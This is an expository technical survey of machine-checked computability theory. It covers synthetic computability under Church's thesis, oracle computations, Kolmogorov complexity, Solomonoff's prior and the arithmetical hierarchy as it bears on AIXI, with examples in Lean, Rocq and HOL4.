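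The undecidability of halting now has a short proof. Suppose a function d decides, for each c, whether program c halts on its own number. Let g(c) be the output of program c on c, plus 1, if d(c) is `true`, and 0 otherwise. This g always has a value, because it runs c on c only when that run halts. By Church's thesis, some program e computes g. Program e halts on every input, so d(e) is `true`, and g(e) is the output of e on e, plus 1. But the output of e on e is g(e), so g(e) = g(e) + 1, which is impossible.

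Nobody had to write a program for g, whereas with `Nat.Partrec` one would have to build g from the eight clauses or from existing lemmas derived from them.

Rice's theorem needs slightly more than Church's thesis. The thesis provides a code for each function in a family f₀, f₁, f₂, …, but the proof of Rice's theorem needs a single function that takes i and returns a code for fᵢ. Earlier authors obtained this function from countable choice, which turns a separate choice for each natural number into one function that makes them all. In *Parametric Church's Thesis*, Forster (2021) instead strengthens Church's thesis to cover families directly, then gives two machine-checked proofs of Rice's theorem that don't use choice and are each about as short as a textbook proof.

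The meaning of these theorems depends on what φ evaluates. Synthetic developments often leave φ unspecified and assume only that some evaluator covers every function. Forster (2020), in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory*, notes that this weaker assumption doesn't exclude an oracle for the halting problem of Turing machines. Such an oracle could be among the functions φ covers, even though one can prove that no function decides φ's own halting problem. A faithful statement that no Turing machine carries out some agent's policy therefore has to use an evaluator for a standard model of computation, though the proofs still seldom mention the model.

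Church's thesis asserts only that every function f has a code. A stronger version provides a function that takes any f and returns a code for it. Forster proves that this version contradicts function extensionality, the principle that two functions with the same values are equal. For a program c, let f(n) be 1 if c has halted within n steps and 0 otherwise. If c never halts, f equals the constant function 0 by extensionality, so both get the same code. If c does halt, the two functions differ somewhere and must get different codes. Comparing the codes would therefore decide the halting problem.

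*Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory* (Knapp 2020) distinguishes computability as a property of a function from computability as a structure that comes with it. The stronger assumption, that every function comes with this structure, is harmless in a logic without extensionality. *‘Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis’* adds it to Martin-Löf type theory, a relative of Rocq's logic, and proves that the result is consistent and that its programs still terminate.

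### The clash with classical logic

Excluded middle implies that each program c either halts on its own number or doesn't, so there is exactly one correct truth value for each c. The principle of unique choice turns any relation with exactly one output for each input into a function. Applied here, it gives a function h that returns `true` if program c halts on its own number and `false` otherwise. The proof above showed that no such function exists if Church's thesis holds, so excluded middle, unique choice and Church's thesis are inconsistent together.

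Forster shows that a much weaker assumption than excluded middle is enough for this, namely that every infinite sequence of truth values either is always `false` or isn't.

The argument fails in Rocq at the last step. With excluded middle as an axiom, one can prove that each program has a correct truth value but still can't define h, because a Rocq function generally can't extract data from a proof that something exists. Searches are an exception. Given a proof that a test succeeds on some natural number, a function can find the first such number by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Forster conjectured in 2020 that excluded middle and Church's thesis are consistent together in Rocq.

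Lean restricts the use of proofs in the same way, but `Classical.choice` removes the restriction. It implies both excluded middle and unique choice, so Church's thesis is provably false in Mathlib, and anyone who added it as an axiom could prove every statement, including `False`. The synthetic definitions fail as well. In Lean, every property is "decidable" in Rocq's sense:

```lean
open Classical in
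theorem all_decidable {X : Type} (p : X → Prop) :
    ∃ f : X → Bool, ∀ x, p x ↔ f x = true :=
  ⟨fun x => decide (p x), fun x => by simp⟩
```

A Lean user could avoid the axiom of choice, but would have to give up most of Mathlib, whose analysis library depends on choice throughout. Mathlib therefore needs `Computable` to single out the computable functions from a much larger collection.

Mathlib and Rocq would state the uncomputability of AIXI differently. In Mathlib, one can define a policy that picks a best action after every history, and the theorem is that no such policy is `Computable`. In Rocq, one would define the relation "action a is best after history h". Every history has a best action by excluded middle, because there are only finitely many actions to compare. The theorem is then that, under Church's thesis, no function picks a best action after every history. This has the same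 content as the Mathlib theorem, but a reader who overlooks that Church's thesis is an axiom here could take it to mean that AIXI is incoherent.

### Markov's principle

Constructive proofs sometimes need a small amount of classical reasoning about searches. Markov's principle supplies it:

$$\neg\neg(\exists n.\ f(n)=\mathsf{true})\ \to\ \exists n.\ f(n)=\mathsf{true}\qquad\text{for every } f:\mathbb N\to\mathsf{bool}.$$

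Under Markov's principle, a search that can't go on forever succeeds. This is trivial in classical mathematics, but a constructive mathematician may object that the assumption gives no bound on how long the search will take. The principle is much weaker than excluded middle, and it is consistent with Church's thesis in several constructive theories.

Post's theorem, that a property is decidable if both it and its negation are semidecidable, depends on Markov's principle. The proof runs two searches side by side on an input x, one for the property and one for its negation. One can show constructively only that they can't both run forever, because then the property and its negation would both be false at x, which is impossible. Markov's principle then guarantees that one of them succeeds.

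The theorem also implies the principle, so a constructive proof of the theorem can't avoid the principle. Suppose the search for an n with f(n) = `true` can't fail, and for every x let p(x) be the statement that such an n exists. Then f semidecides p. The negation of p is never true, so a search that never succeeds semidecides it. By Post's theorem p is decidable, so either such an n exists or it doesn't, and our assumption rules out the second case.

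### Oracles as relations

Under Church's thesis, a halting oracle can't be a function. Assuming a separate evaluator for programs with that oracle doesn't help. Forster points out that Rocq can convert any program that always halts, whatever evaluator runs it, into an ordinary function by searching for the step at which it halts. This would turn the oracle into a function that decides halting.

*Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (Forster, Kirst and Mück, 2023) represents an oracle as a relation R, where R q a means that a is an answer to question q. One can define a relation without having an algorithm for it. An oracle computation F takes R and returns a relation between inputs and outputs.

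F needs a restriction. Otherwise it could ignore the oracle and return the relation between each x and the truth value of p(x), and every problem would reduce to every other. Forster, Kirst and Mück require F to come from a tree, a partial function

$$\tau : I \to A^{*} \rightharpoonup Q + O.$$

Given an input from I and the list of answers so far, τ returns the next question from Q, returns a final output from O, or runs forever. F relates input i to output o exactly when some finite list of questions, with answers that agree with R, leads τ to output o. Since τ is an ordinary partial function, it counts as computable without any machine model.

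For example, let F output `true` on input i if the oracle answers `true` to every question below i. On input 3, the tree starts with question 0. If the answer is `true`, it continues to question 1, and then question 2, and after a third `true` it outputs `true`. If any answer is `false`, it loops forever.

A run that halts has queried the oracle only finitely many times, so changing the oracle's other answers can't affect the output. Logicians call this property continuity. It excludes, for instance, an F that outputs `true` exactly when the oracle returns `false` on every input, since no program can make infinitely many queries before it halts.

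Continuity alone is too weak, however. Let F output a value if the oracle answers `true` to at least one question. This F is continuous because one answer is enough to justify the output, but Forster and colleagues prove that it has no tree. A tree for F couldn't produce an output before asking anything, because it would then do so even with an oracle that never answers. So it starts with some question q₀. Now take an oracle that has no answer to q₀ but answers `true` to everything else. F should produce an output, but the tree waits forever for the answer to q₀. (With an oracle that always answers, asking 0, 1, 2 and so on would work.)

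Trees also have the advantage of being functions on plain data, so Church's thesis gives them codes, which one can use to list all oracle computations. Earlier synthetic definitions didn't reduce oracle computations to functions on plain data, so it was unclear how to derive such a list from Church's thesis.

A property p is Turing reducible to q if some F with a tree turns the correct answers about q into exactly the correct answers about p. Forster and colleagues prove these facts in about 2,500 lines of Rocq, on top of an existing library:

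| Theorem | What it needs beyond Rocq's logic |
|---|---|
| Turing reducibility is reflexive and transitive | nothing |
| Any two problems have a least upper bound | nothing |
| If p and its negation are semidecidable relative to q, p is Turing reducible to q | nothing |
| If p is Turing reducible to a decidable q, p is decidable | Markov's principle, and equivalent to it |
| Some Turing reductions can't fix all their questions in advance | excluded middle and an axiom for synthetic computability |

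Post's theorem needs Markov's principle because a decider must return a truth value for every x. The oracle version needs no extra axiom, since a Turing reduction only has to agree with the truth once someone has established whether p(x) holds, and at that point one of the two searches is sure to succeed.

Working constructively can also make easy facts hard to prove. In a textbook, every problem is Turing reducible to its negation, because a program can flip the oracle's answers. Forster and colleagues show that, given Markov's principle, excluded middle follows if this reduction holds for every problem.

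Forster, Kirst and Mück (2024), in *The Kleene-Post and Post’s Theorem in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions*, use the same definition to prove that two problems exist, neither of which is Turing reducible to the other. The usual proof builds both problems bit by bit, as two growing strings. In an earlier version, *Synthetic Versions of the Kleene-Post and Post’s Theorem*, Kirst, Mück and Forster (2022) explain that these strings can't be defined as a function of the stage, because both problems would then be decidable, so they define the construction as a relation instead. The 2024 paper also gives the first consistency proof for a suitable axiom that enumerates oracle computations.

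*Oracle Modalities* (Swan, 2024) gives a rival definition in homotopy type theory, where proofs of equality behave like paths in a space. Each oracle determines an operation on types called a modality. Applied to ℕ, the modality adds the numbers that one could compute with the oracle's help. Trees record every question, but Swan's construction makes a computation equal to its continuation once the answer is available, so no function's output can depend on how many questions it took to reach a number.

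Under suitable conditions, the types that a modality leaves unchanged form a model of homotopy type theory. A theorem proved without an oracle can then hold relative to an oracle without a new proof, whereas Forster and colleagues had to prove Post's theorem again for trees. Swan assumes two axioms, a form of Markov's principle and a form of choice for computable functions, and has checked the main results in Agda. The drawback is that homotopy type theory proves unique choice, so users who want Church's thesis have to give up excluded middle.

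### Shorter proofs, less analysis

Synthetic proofs are still far shorter than proofs based on machine models, but synthetic computability is no longer the only feasible way to formalize computability theory. Forster and colleagues argue that it is, because textbook proofs leave out too much detail about programs. Their claim was fair in 2023, when few machine-checked proofs based on machine models went beyond Rice's theorem. Since then, Park has taken on the Kleene-Post theorem in Lean, and AI provers have supplied the missing half of the equivalence with Turing machines.

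Constructive type theory also simplifies some of the logic that agent foundations uses. The proof that two copies of FairBot cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which requires an arithmetic formula that expresses provability. Bailitis obtains such a formula from Church's thesis without encoding proofs as numbers. However, that formula only picks out the provable sentences. Löb's theorem also requires certain facts about provability to be provable in arithmetic, so the encoding can't be skipped entirely.

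Rocq is attractive for positive results such as the existence of a logical inductor, because one could define the prices as an ordinary function of the day and prove by classical reasoning that no trader exploits them. The function remains computable even if that proof uses excluded middle. The search for each day's prices, which looks for an approximate fixed point, can also rely on a classical proof that it succeeds. The traders are harder to formalize because their polynomial time limits still require a machine model.

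Many other objects in agent foundations are limits or fixed points that no algorithm computes, so under Church's thesis they don't exist as functions. If a real number is given by a function that returns rational approximations to any desired precision, then Solomonoff's prior can't be a function from strings to real numbers, because Church's thesis would make it computable. A reflective oracle can't be a function either, since Leike and colleagues proved that none is computable. One can still describe both as relations, but Mathlib's theorems about real-valued functions have to be redone for them.

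Church's thesis also refutes some general theorems of analysis. Weak Kőnig's lemma states that a tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s with arbitrarily long branches has an infinite branch. Analysts use it, often without naming it, to get a limit from a sequence of approximations. Stephen Kleene constructed a computable tree of this kind with no computable infinite branch. Let d(n) be the opposite of program n's output on input n if that output is 0 or 1, and undefined otherwise. A string of length k belongs to the tree if it agrees with every value of d at positions below k that can be found within k steps of computation. Copying the values found so far and writing 0 elsewhere gives such a string of every length. An infinite branch would be a function that agrees with d wherever d is defined. By Church's thesis, some program n would compute this function, so its value at n would have to equal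 d(n), which is the opposite of that value.

Knapp gives Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, about the convergence of long-run averages, as another classical result with no constructive solution. Weakening a theorem or adding assumptions can often recover something useful, but that is new mathematics, and someone would have to do it before formalizing the agent-foundations result itself.

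## Approximation from below: Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior assigns a real number to every finite binary string. Mathlib's `Computable` doesn't apply to it because real numbers have no finite encoding. A formal claim about the prior's computability must instead refer to rational approximations, which a program can compute.

### Computable and lower semicomputable functions

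Let f be a function from binary strings to real numbers. It is computable, in the sense that Wyeth and colleagues call "estimable", if some program takes a string x and a number n and returns a rational number within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x). It is lower semicomputable if some program takes x and n and returns a rational number that never decreases as n grows and converges to f(x). For functions without negative values, the second definition looks like this in Lean:

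```lean
def LowerSemicomputable (f : List Bool → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ a : List Bool → ℕ → ℕ, Computable₂ a ∧
    (∀ x, Monotone fun n => (a x n : ℝ) / 2 ^ n) ∧
    ∀ x, Filter.Tendsto (fun n => (a x n : ℝ) / 2 ^ n)
      Filter.atTop (nhds (f x))
```

The natural number `a x n` stands for the fraction `a x n` / 2ⁿ, so the definition needs no encoding of the rationals. This loses no generality, because rounding the nth approximation down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ doesn't change the limit or make the sequence decrease. Only `a` has to be computable (`Computable₂` is `Computable` for functions of two arguments). The rest of the definition is ordinary analysis, and f can be any function.

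Equivalently, f is lower semicomputable if a program can list all pairs (x, q) where q is a rational number below f(x). To produce the list from the approximations, the program computes them for more and more x and n, and lists (x, q) once some approximation to f(x) exceeds q. In the other direction, the nth approximation to f(x) is the largest q that appears with x among the first n entries of the list, or 0 if no positive q does. Leike and Hutter define lower semicomputability using the list.

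For example, let h be the sum of 2^−(c+1) over the numbers c of all programs that halt on input 0. We can approximate h from below by running the first n programs for n steps each and adding the terms of those that have halted. If h were computable, we could decide whether program k halts by increasing n until the total was less than 2^−(k+1) below h. If program k hadn't halted by then, it never would, because its term would push the total above h. So h is lower semicomputable but not computable. A real number can be uncomputable because it can encode the answers to infinitely many questions, whereas every natural number is computable, including the Goldbach constant.

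Formalizers also have to distinguish < from ≤. A table in Leike and Hutter's paper states that for a lower semicomputable f, the pairs (x, q) with f(x) < q are the complement of a set that a program can list. This holds for f(x) ≤ q, but not always for f(x) < q. Let f(x) be 1 − 2⁻ᵗ if program x halts after exactly t steps, and 1 if it never halts. The values 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of steps x has run, approach f(x) from below, so f is lower semicomputable. But f(x) < 1 exactly when x halts, and no program can list the programs that never halt. A human reader can easily correct the table, but Lean would accept no proof of that entry as printed.

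### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff's prior favours data that short programs can produce, and Kolmogorov complexity measures how short those programs are. Let U be a machine that takes a binary string as its program and may print another binary string. The complexity of x on U, written C_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program on any reasonable machine. Most million-bit strings don't, because there are far more of them than there are short programs.

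```lean
noncomputable def complexity (U : List Bool →. List Bool)
    (x : List Bool) : ℕ∞ :=
  ⨅ (p : List Bool) (_ : x ∈ U p), (p.length : ℕ∞)
```

The symbol `⨅` takes the minimum length over all programs p that print x. Classical logic guarantees that this minimum exists, but the definition gives no algorithm for finding it. The result has type `ℕ∞`, the natural numbers with infinity added, so that a string no program prints has infinite complexity. With ordinary natural numbers, Mathlib sets the minimum of the empty set to 0, so such a string would count as the simplest of all. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, solves the same problem in HOL4 with an option type, where `NONE` stands for infinity.

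The complexity of a string depends on the machine, but a universal machine U gives a complexity that exceeds any other machine V's by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. U reads a header that describes V, followed by a program for V, and then does what V would do. The header has to mark where it ends. One of Catt's encodings writes a description e as |e| ones, a zero and then e itself, so 101 becomes 1110101. The header then adds 2|e| + 1 bits to the length of V's program.

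The invariance theorem states that for every partial recursive V there is a constant c such that, for all x,

$$C_U(x) \le C_V(x) + c.$$

If V has no program for x, the right side is infinite and the inequality holds. Otherwise, let p be a shortest program for x on V. The header for V followed by p makes U print x, so c can be the length of the header. The proof gives no way to find p, but a classical system only requires that p exist.

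The formal statement must fix the constant before quantifying over x. In Catt's version, the constant is a function of U and the number of V's program, and "for all x" comes after it. If each x could have its own constant, the theorem would be nearly trivial. V must also be partial recursive. Otherwise, for any U, one can prove classically that some uncomputable V has very short programs for a sequence of strings that are increasingly complex on U, so no constant bounds the difference in complexity.

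Even the correct theorem barely constrains the complexity of a particular string. A universal machine can reserve the one-bit program 0 for any chosen string and run its other programs after an initial 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the gap between two machines' complexities for a given string can therefore be any size. A formal claim about a single string's complexity has no content until U is fixed.

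### Why complexity is uncomputable

The standard proof that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable adapts Berry's paradox to programs. In the paradox, the phrase "the smallest number not definable in under twenty words" seems to define that number in nine words.

Suppose a program could compute C_U. Let f(m) be the first string, in some fixed order, whose complexity is at least m. Such a string exists because fewer than 2ᵐ programs have fewer than m bits. A program could compute f by testing strings one at a time. So U could print f(m) from a fixed piece of code followed by the binary digits of m, and the complexity of f(m) would be at most the number of those digits plus a constant. If the constant is 1,000, then f(2,000) has complexity at most 1,011, because 2,000 has 11 binary digits. This contradicts the definition of f, which requires f(2,000) to have complexity at least 2,000.

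In HOL4 or Lean, f can be defined as a minimum, so it exists whether or not complexity is computable. The proof uses that assumption only to show that f is computable. Without the assumption, f(m) is still a string of complexity at least m, but no short program finds it.

Catt's theorem assumes that U can simulate every program but not that U is itself a program, so as stated it also covers machines that consult an oracle. The proof doesn't need U to be a program, because even a more powerful U has fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits.

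If U is a program, one can approximate the complexity of x from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. One never knows how far to continue for a given accuracy, as Gács (2021) points out in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, because a shorter program might still be running.

Constructive systems need a different definition, because without excluded middle one can't prove in general that a nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element. One can still define the relation "n is the length of a shortest program for x", but Church's thesis rules out a function that returns n for each x, by Berry's argument. In *Exploring randomness computably*, Trucchi, Kirst and Forster set out a plan to formalize Kolmogorov complexity and randomness in Rocq.

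### No computable predictor is universal

A predictor takes the bits seen so far and returns a probability for each possible next bit. Ideally, one predictor would learn every computable sequence, meaning that its probability for the correct next bit converges to 1. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can do this.

For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence on which it never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. At each step, we compute the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1 and choose a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is.

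For example, Laplace's rule predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2) after seeing k ones in t bits. If we always choose the less likely bit, and choose 0 when there is a tie, the first bit is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1. The counts are now equal, which is another tie, so the sequence continues 010101… forever. Most people would spot this pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2.

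A formal proof needs more care if a program can only approximate the probabilities, because the program can't always decide whether one of them is at most 1/2. It can instead compute both probabilities to within 1/8 and choose a bit whose approximation is at most 5/8. Such a bit always exists, since at least one true probability is at most 1/2. The chosen bit's true probability is at most 3/4, so the probabilities of the chosen bits can't converge to 1.

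A universal predictor nevertheless exists. There are countably many computable probability measures on sequences, so in classical logic one can list them, give each a positive weight and add them up. Sterkenburg shows that the resulting predictor converges to the right probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data. In Lean, one could define this predictor, mark it `noncomputable` and prove that it learns every computable sequence. The theorem would be correct but would not provide even an algorithm for approximating the predictor.

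Some programs compute measures, others loop forever or return invalid output, and no program can list exactly those that compute measures. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by using a larger class that a program can list.

### Listing all the semimeasures

A semimeasure ν assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each finite string such that

$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1).$$

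We can think of ν(x) as the probability that a machine with random input prints something that begins with x. Any gap between the two sides is the probability that the machine prints x and then runs forever without printing anything else. If there are no gaps and the empty string has weight 1, ν is a probability measure.

To list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, we can't check which programs approximate one, because that is undecidable. Instead, we trim the output of every program until it has to be a semimeasure, without changing the ones that were semimeasures already. At stage n, the procedure for program e is:

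1. Run the program for n steps on each pair (x, k), where x has at most n bits and k is at most n. Record the largest value so far for each x, or 0 if there is none.
2. Starting with the longest strings, raise the value of x to the sum of the values of x0 and x1 if it is below that sum.
3. If the value of the empty string is now above 1, discard the new values and keep those of the previous stage for good.

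Suppose a program has returned 0.5 for 00, 0.2 for 01, 0.6 for 0 and 0.3 for 1. The second step raises the value of 0 to 0.7 and that of the empty string to 1. If the program later returned 0.4 for 1, the values of 0 and 1 would total 1.1, so the second step would leave all the values unchanged.

Every stage halts, and the values never decrease. The inequalities hold at each stage and therefore in the limit. If the program approximates a semimeasure ν from below, its values never exceed ν. Raising them can't push them above ν, because ν(x) is at least ν(x0) + ν(x1). The third step therefore never takes effect, and the limit is ν. The result is a list ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, … of semimeasures that contains every lower semicomputable one, with many repetitions.

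In Lean, one has to prove that the trimmed approximation is computable as a function of e, x and n together. Mathlib's fuel-limited evaluator can run the programs in the first step. Choice would give a list of the same semimeasures in a line or two, but adding them up in that order might not give a lower semicomputable function, because choice doesn't guarantee the uniformity that trimming provides.

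### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's prior, in Levin's version, is the sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i = 2^{-(i+1)}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so ξ is a semimeasure. We can approximate ξ(x) from below by adding the first n terms, using the stage-n approximation for each νᵢ(x). As n grows, the sum gains terms and no term decreases. The universal mixture ξ is therefore one of the νᵢ.

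No term of the sum ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢνᵢ(x) is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i and x. This property, called domination, takes one line to prove in any system that has infinite sums. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also allows weights that are only lower semicomputable, such as 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the complexity of i. The same approximation from below works for these weights. A semimeasure listed several times gets the sum of its weights.

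For example, a mixture of three semimeasures can give weight 1/2 to a fair coin, 1/4 to a machine that prints 1 forever, and 1/8 to a machine that prints 11 and then nothing more.

| Bits so far | Coin | Ones forever | 11, then nothing | Mixture | Next bit 1 | Next bit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
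| 111 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After the string 11, the mixture's probabilities for the next bit add up to 0.75, and the missing 0.25 is the probability that no more bits come. A third 1 rules out the machine that stops. After ten ones, the mixture gives another 1 probability 0.999. It gives a string of ones a weight of at least 1/4, however long the string is. A predictor's loss on a string is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the string. The mixture therefore loses at most 2 bits in total on this sequence, whereas the coin loses 1 bit on every symbol.

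The mixture's loss exceeds that of νᵢ by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) on any string. Leike and Hutter also quote Solomonoff's theorem that, when a computable source generates the data, the expected squared errors of the prior's predictions sum over all time to at most ln √2 times the length of the source's shortest program. If that program is 100 bits long, the total is at most 35.

A formalizer can define Solomonoff's prior in three ways: as the output probabilities of a universal machine, as a mixture like ξ, or as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates the others. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Wood and colleagues proved in 2013 that the first two definitions give the same class of functions and that the third also admits others. A theorem about all dominating semimeasures is therefore stronger than one about all universal machines.

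The predictions are harder to approximate than the prior. The probability that 1 follows x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), and AIXI plans with such quotients. Lower bounds on the numerator and the denominator don't give a lower bound on the quotient, since the denominator may still grow.

The predictions are limit computable, but Sterkenburg proves that they aren't lower semicomputable. If they were, we could feed the predictor 1s until a lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, which must happen eventually because the predictor learns the sequence of all 1s. We could then feed it a 0, go back to 1s, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts its universality.

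To act on a prediction, an agent has to stop approximating at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Any program that approximates Solomonoff's prior and acts on the result therefore fails to learn some computable sequence.

### The HOL4 development

Catt wrote the HOL4 development with Michael Norrish, on top of Norrish's library for the lambda calculus. It is about 5,800 lines long. The definitions and the invariance theorem take up 254 lines. The proof that complexity is uncomputable takes up 528, about a third of which establish facts about a stand-in for the logarithm. The largest part, at 2,031 lines, is Kraft's inequality and its converse.

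A set of strings is prefix-free if no string in it is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality states that the sum of 2^−|p| over all strings p in such a set is at most 1. The proof matches each p with the numbers in [0, 1) whose binary digits begin with p. These form an interval of length 2^−|p|, and the intervals don't overlap. Catt avoids infinite sums by proving the bound for the strings shorter than n, for every n.

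If the programs that halt on a machine form a prefix-free set, the length of the shortest program that outputs x is the prefix complexity of x, written K(x). Catt uses Kraft's inequality to justify weighting x by 2^−K(x). The formal theorem bounds the sum of 2^−|p| over all halting programs p, where |p| is the length of p. The same bound holds for the sum of the weights because different strings have different shortest programs, but K doesn't appear in the theorem as printed.

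These weights apply to whole strings, whereas Solomonoff's prior assigns weights to the beginnings of sequences. Solomonoff's prior gives a string of n zeros a weight above some fixed positive constant for every n, because one machine prints zeros forever. The same string's weight 2^−K(x) must shrink towards 0 as n grows, because the weights of all strings add up to at most 1. Catt leaves Solomonoff's distribution to future work, along with the proof that complexity can be approximated from above.

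Some of the inequalities are also weaker than those in textbooks. The bound on the plain complexity of a pair (x, y) has an extra term of twice the length of y, although Catt notes that only a logarithmic term is unavoidable.

### The Lean development

*Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (Milovanov, February 2026) announced a Lean library built on Mathlib's partial recursive functions. At the time, the library contained a universal machine, the invariance theorem, the existence of incompressible strings, and a Berry-style proof that complexity is uncomputable.

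By June it also had prefix complexity, lower semicomputable semimeasures, mixtures and lemmas on domination. The library's description at the time on Reservoir, Lean's package index, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, described this part as still under development. In particular, it did not claim the textbook equivalence between complexity and the logarithm of a universal semimeasure. Many of the library's semimeasure results use the nonnegative reals with infinity added, where every infinite sum has a value without a convergence proof.

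Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) lists a new release on November 15. The current description, Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, includes Solomonoff induction and a related predictor by Milovanov. Given data x, that predictor selects the computable measure Q that minimizes 3·K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), which balances the simplicity of Q against its fit to x. Milovanov proved in Lean that the predictor's total squared error is finite for every computable source. The work also produced a counterexample to a lemma in Milovanov's published proof from 2024.

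The library covers only selected results from its main textbook, and a table lists the missing ones. By Chaitin's theorem, a sound formal system can't prove "x has complexity above m" once m is large enough. Otherwise a short program could search for such a proof and print x, as in Berry's paradox. Milovanov proves incompleteness theorems like this for an abstract formal system with certain properties. To apply them to Peano arithmetic, someone still has to show in Lean that it has those properties.

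*Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (2026) already builds on the library. It takes its definition of prefix complexity and its standard estimates from a fixed version of Milovanov's code, and uses them to prove its main results in Lean. Fixing the version prevents later changes to the library from altering the definitions the theorems rely on, which is a sensible precaution given how much the library has grown in nine months.

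## Computability in the limit: AIXI and its approximations

AIXI plans its actions with a mixture like Solomonoff's, and no program can carry out its policy exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty with AIXI. But some uncomputable problems are much harder than others. The halting problem is limit computable, which means that a program can guess the answer in each case and revise its guess finitely many times before settling on the right one. For harder problems, no program can do this in every case. Whether AIXI is limit computable depends on how it is defined and on whether its choices must be exactly optimal.

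### Counting quantifiers

Logicians sort properties of natural numbers by the quantifiers needed to define them. In this table, R is any property that a program can decide.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | there is an a with R(x, a) | program x halts on input 0 |
| Π₁ | for every a, R(x, a) | program x never halts on input 0 |
| Σ₂ | there is an a such that for every b, R(x, a, b) | program x halts on only finitely many inputs |
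| Π₂ | for every a there is a b with R(x, a, b) | program x halts on every input |

Σ₃ and Π₃ have three alternating quantifiers, and so on. A property is Δₙ if it is both Σₙ and Πₙ, and the Δ₁ properties are the decidable ones. This classification is the arithmetical hierarchy. In Lean, one can define a level like this:

```lean
def Sigma₂ (p : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∃ R : ℕ × ℕ × ℕ → Prop, ComputablePred R ∧
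    ∀ x, p x ↔ ∃ a, ∀ b, R (x, a, b)
```

*Arithmetic hierarchy of propositions in Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) asks whether Lean can assign a level to a single proposition. Johan Commelin replied that this doesn't work for arbitrary propositions, and that one would have to define a separate type of formulas and count the quantifiers there. Lean treats equivalent propositions as equal, so every true proposition equals `True`, however many quantifiers it was written with. The definition above avoids this problem because it applies to a property of natural numbers rather than to a single proposition.

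A policy maps each history of actions and observations to the next action. It is limit computable if a program's guesses settle on the right action for every history:

```lean
def LimitComputable (π : History → Action) : Prop :=
  ∃ g : History → ℕ → Action, Computable₂ g ∧
    ∀ h, ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, g h n = π h
```

A yes-or-no property is limit computable exactly when it is Δ₂. If the guesses about x settle, then x has the property exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ₂ condition. It also has the property exactly when every stage has a later stage with the guess "yes", which is a Π₂ condition. Conversely, every Δ₂ property is limit computable by the limit lemma.

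### The limit lemma

The limit lemma states that a function is limit computable exactly when a program with an oracle for the halting problem can compute it.

Suppose the guesses g(x, 0), g(x, 1), … settle on f(x). For each stage s, a program can look for a change of guess after stage s and halt if it finds one. With the oracle, we can ask whether this program halts for s = 0, then s = 1, and so on. When the oracle first answers "no", the guess at that stage is final. Lecture notes from Dartmouth prove this direction in the same way.

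Suppose program P computes f with the halting oracle. To make the nth guess at f(x), we run P on x for n steps. Whenever P queries the oracle about whether some program halts, we run that program for n steps and answer "yes" only if it has stopped. Early answers may be wrong. But with the true oracle, P halts after finitely many steps and so makes only finitely many queries. For large enough n, every answer is therefore right and the guess is f(x).

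The oracle also computes every Δ₂ property. A Σ₂ condition holds if some a makes a Π₁ condition true, and the oracle can check each a. Since a Δ₂ property and its negation are both Σ₂, searching for a suitable a for each in parallel decides the property, as in Post's theorem. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) states the version Post proved for all levels.

Zeng (2024), in *Post's Problem and the Priority Method in Synthetic Computability*, proved both directions of the limit lemma for properties in Coq (now Rocq), without a machine model. The proof assumes that every infinite sequence of truth values either contains a `true` or is `false` throughout. Zeng's definition of limit computability requires that the guesses for x settle on `true` if and only if x has the property, and on `false` if and only if it doesn't. A shorter definition would require the guesses to settle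 for every x, but in constructive logic this implies that each x either has the property or lacks it.

In Saarland University's *Limit Lemma* source file, the comment on the theorem `turing_red_K_lim` states the converse of the theorem. Rocq ignores comments, so the proof is unaffected, but the comment would mislead a reader who relies on it.

### Limits of real numbers

Leike and Hutter call a real-valued function f limit computable if the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q is Δ₂. Wyeth and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only a computable sequence of rationals that converges to f(x). Some theorems hold under one definition but not the other.

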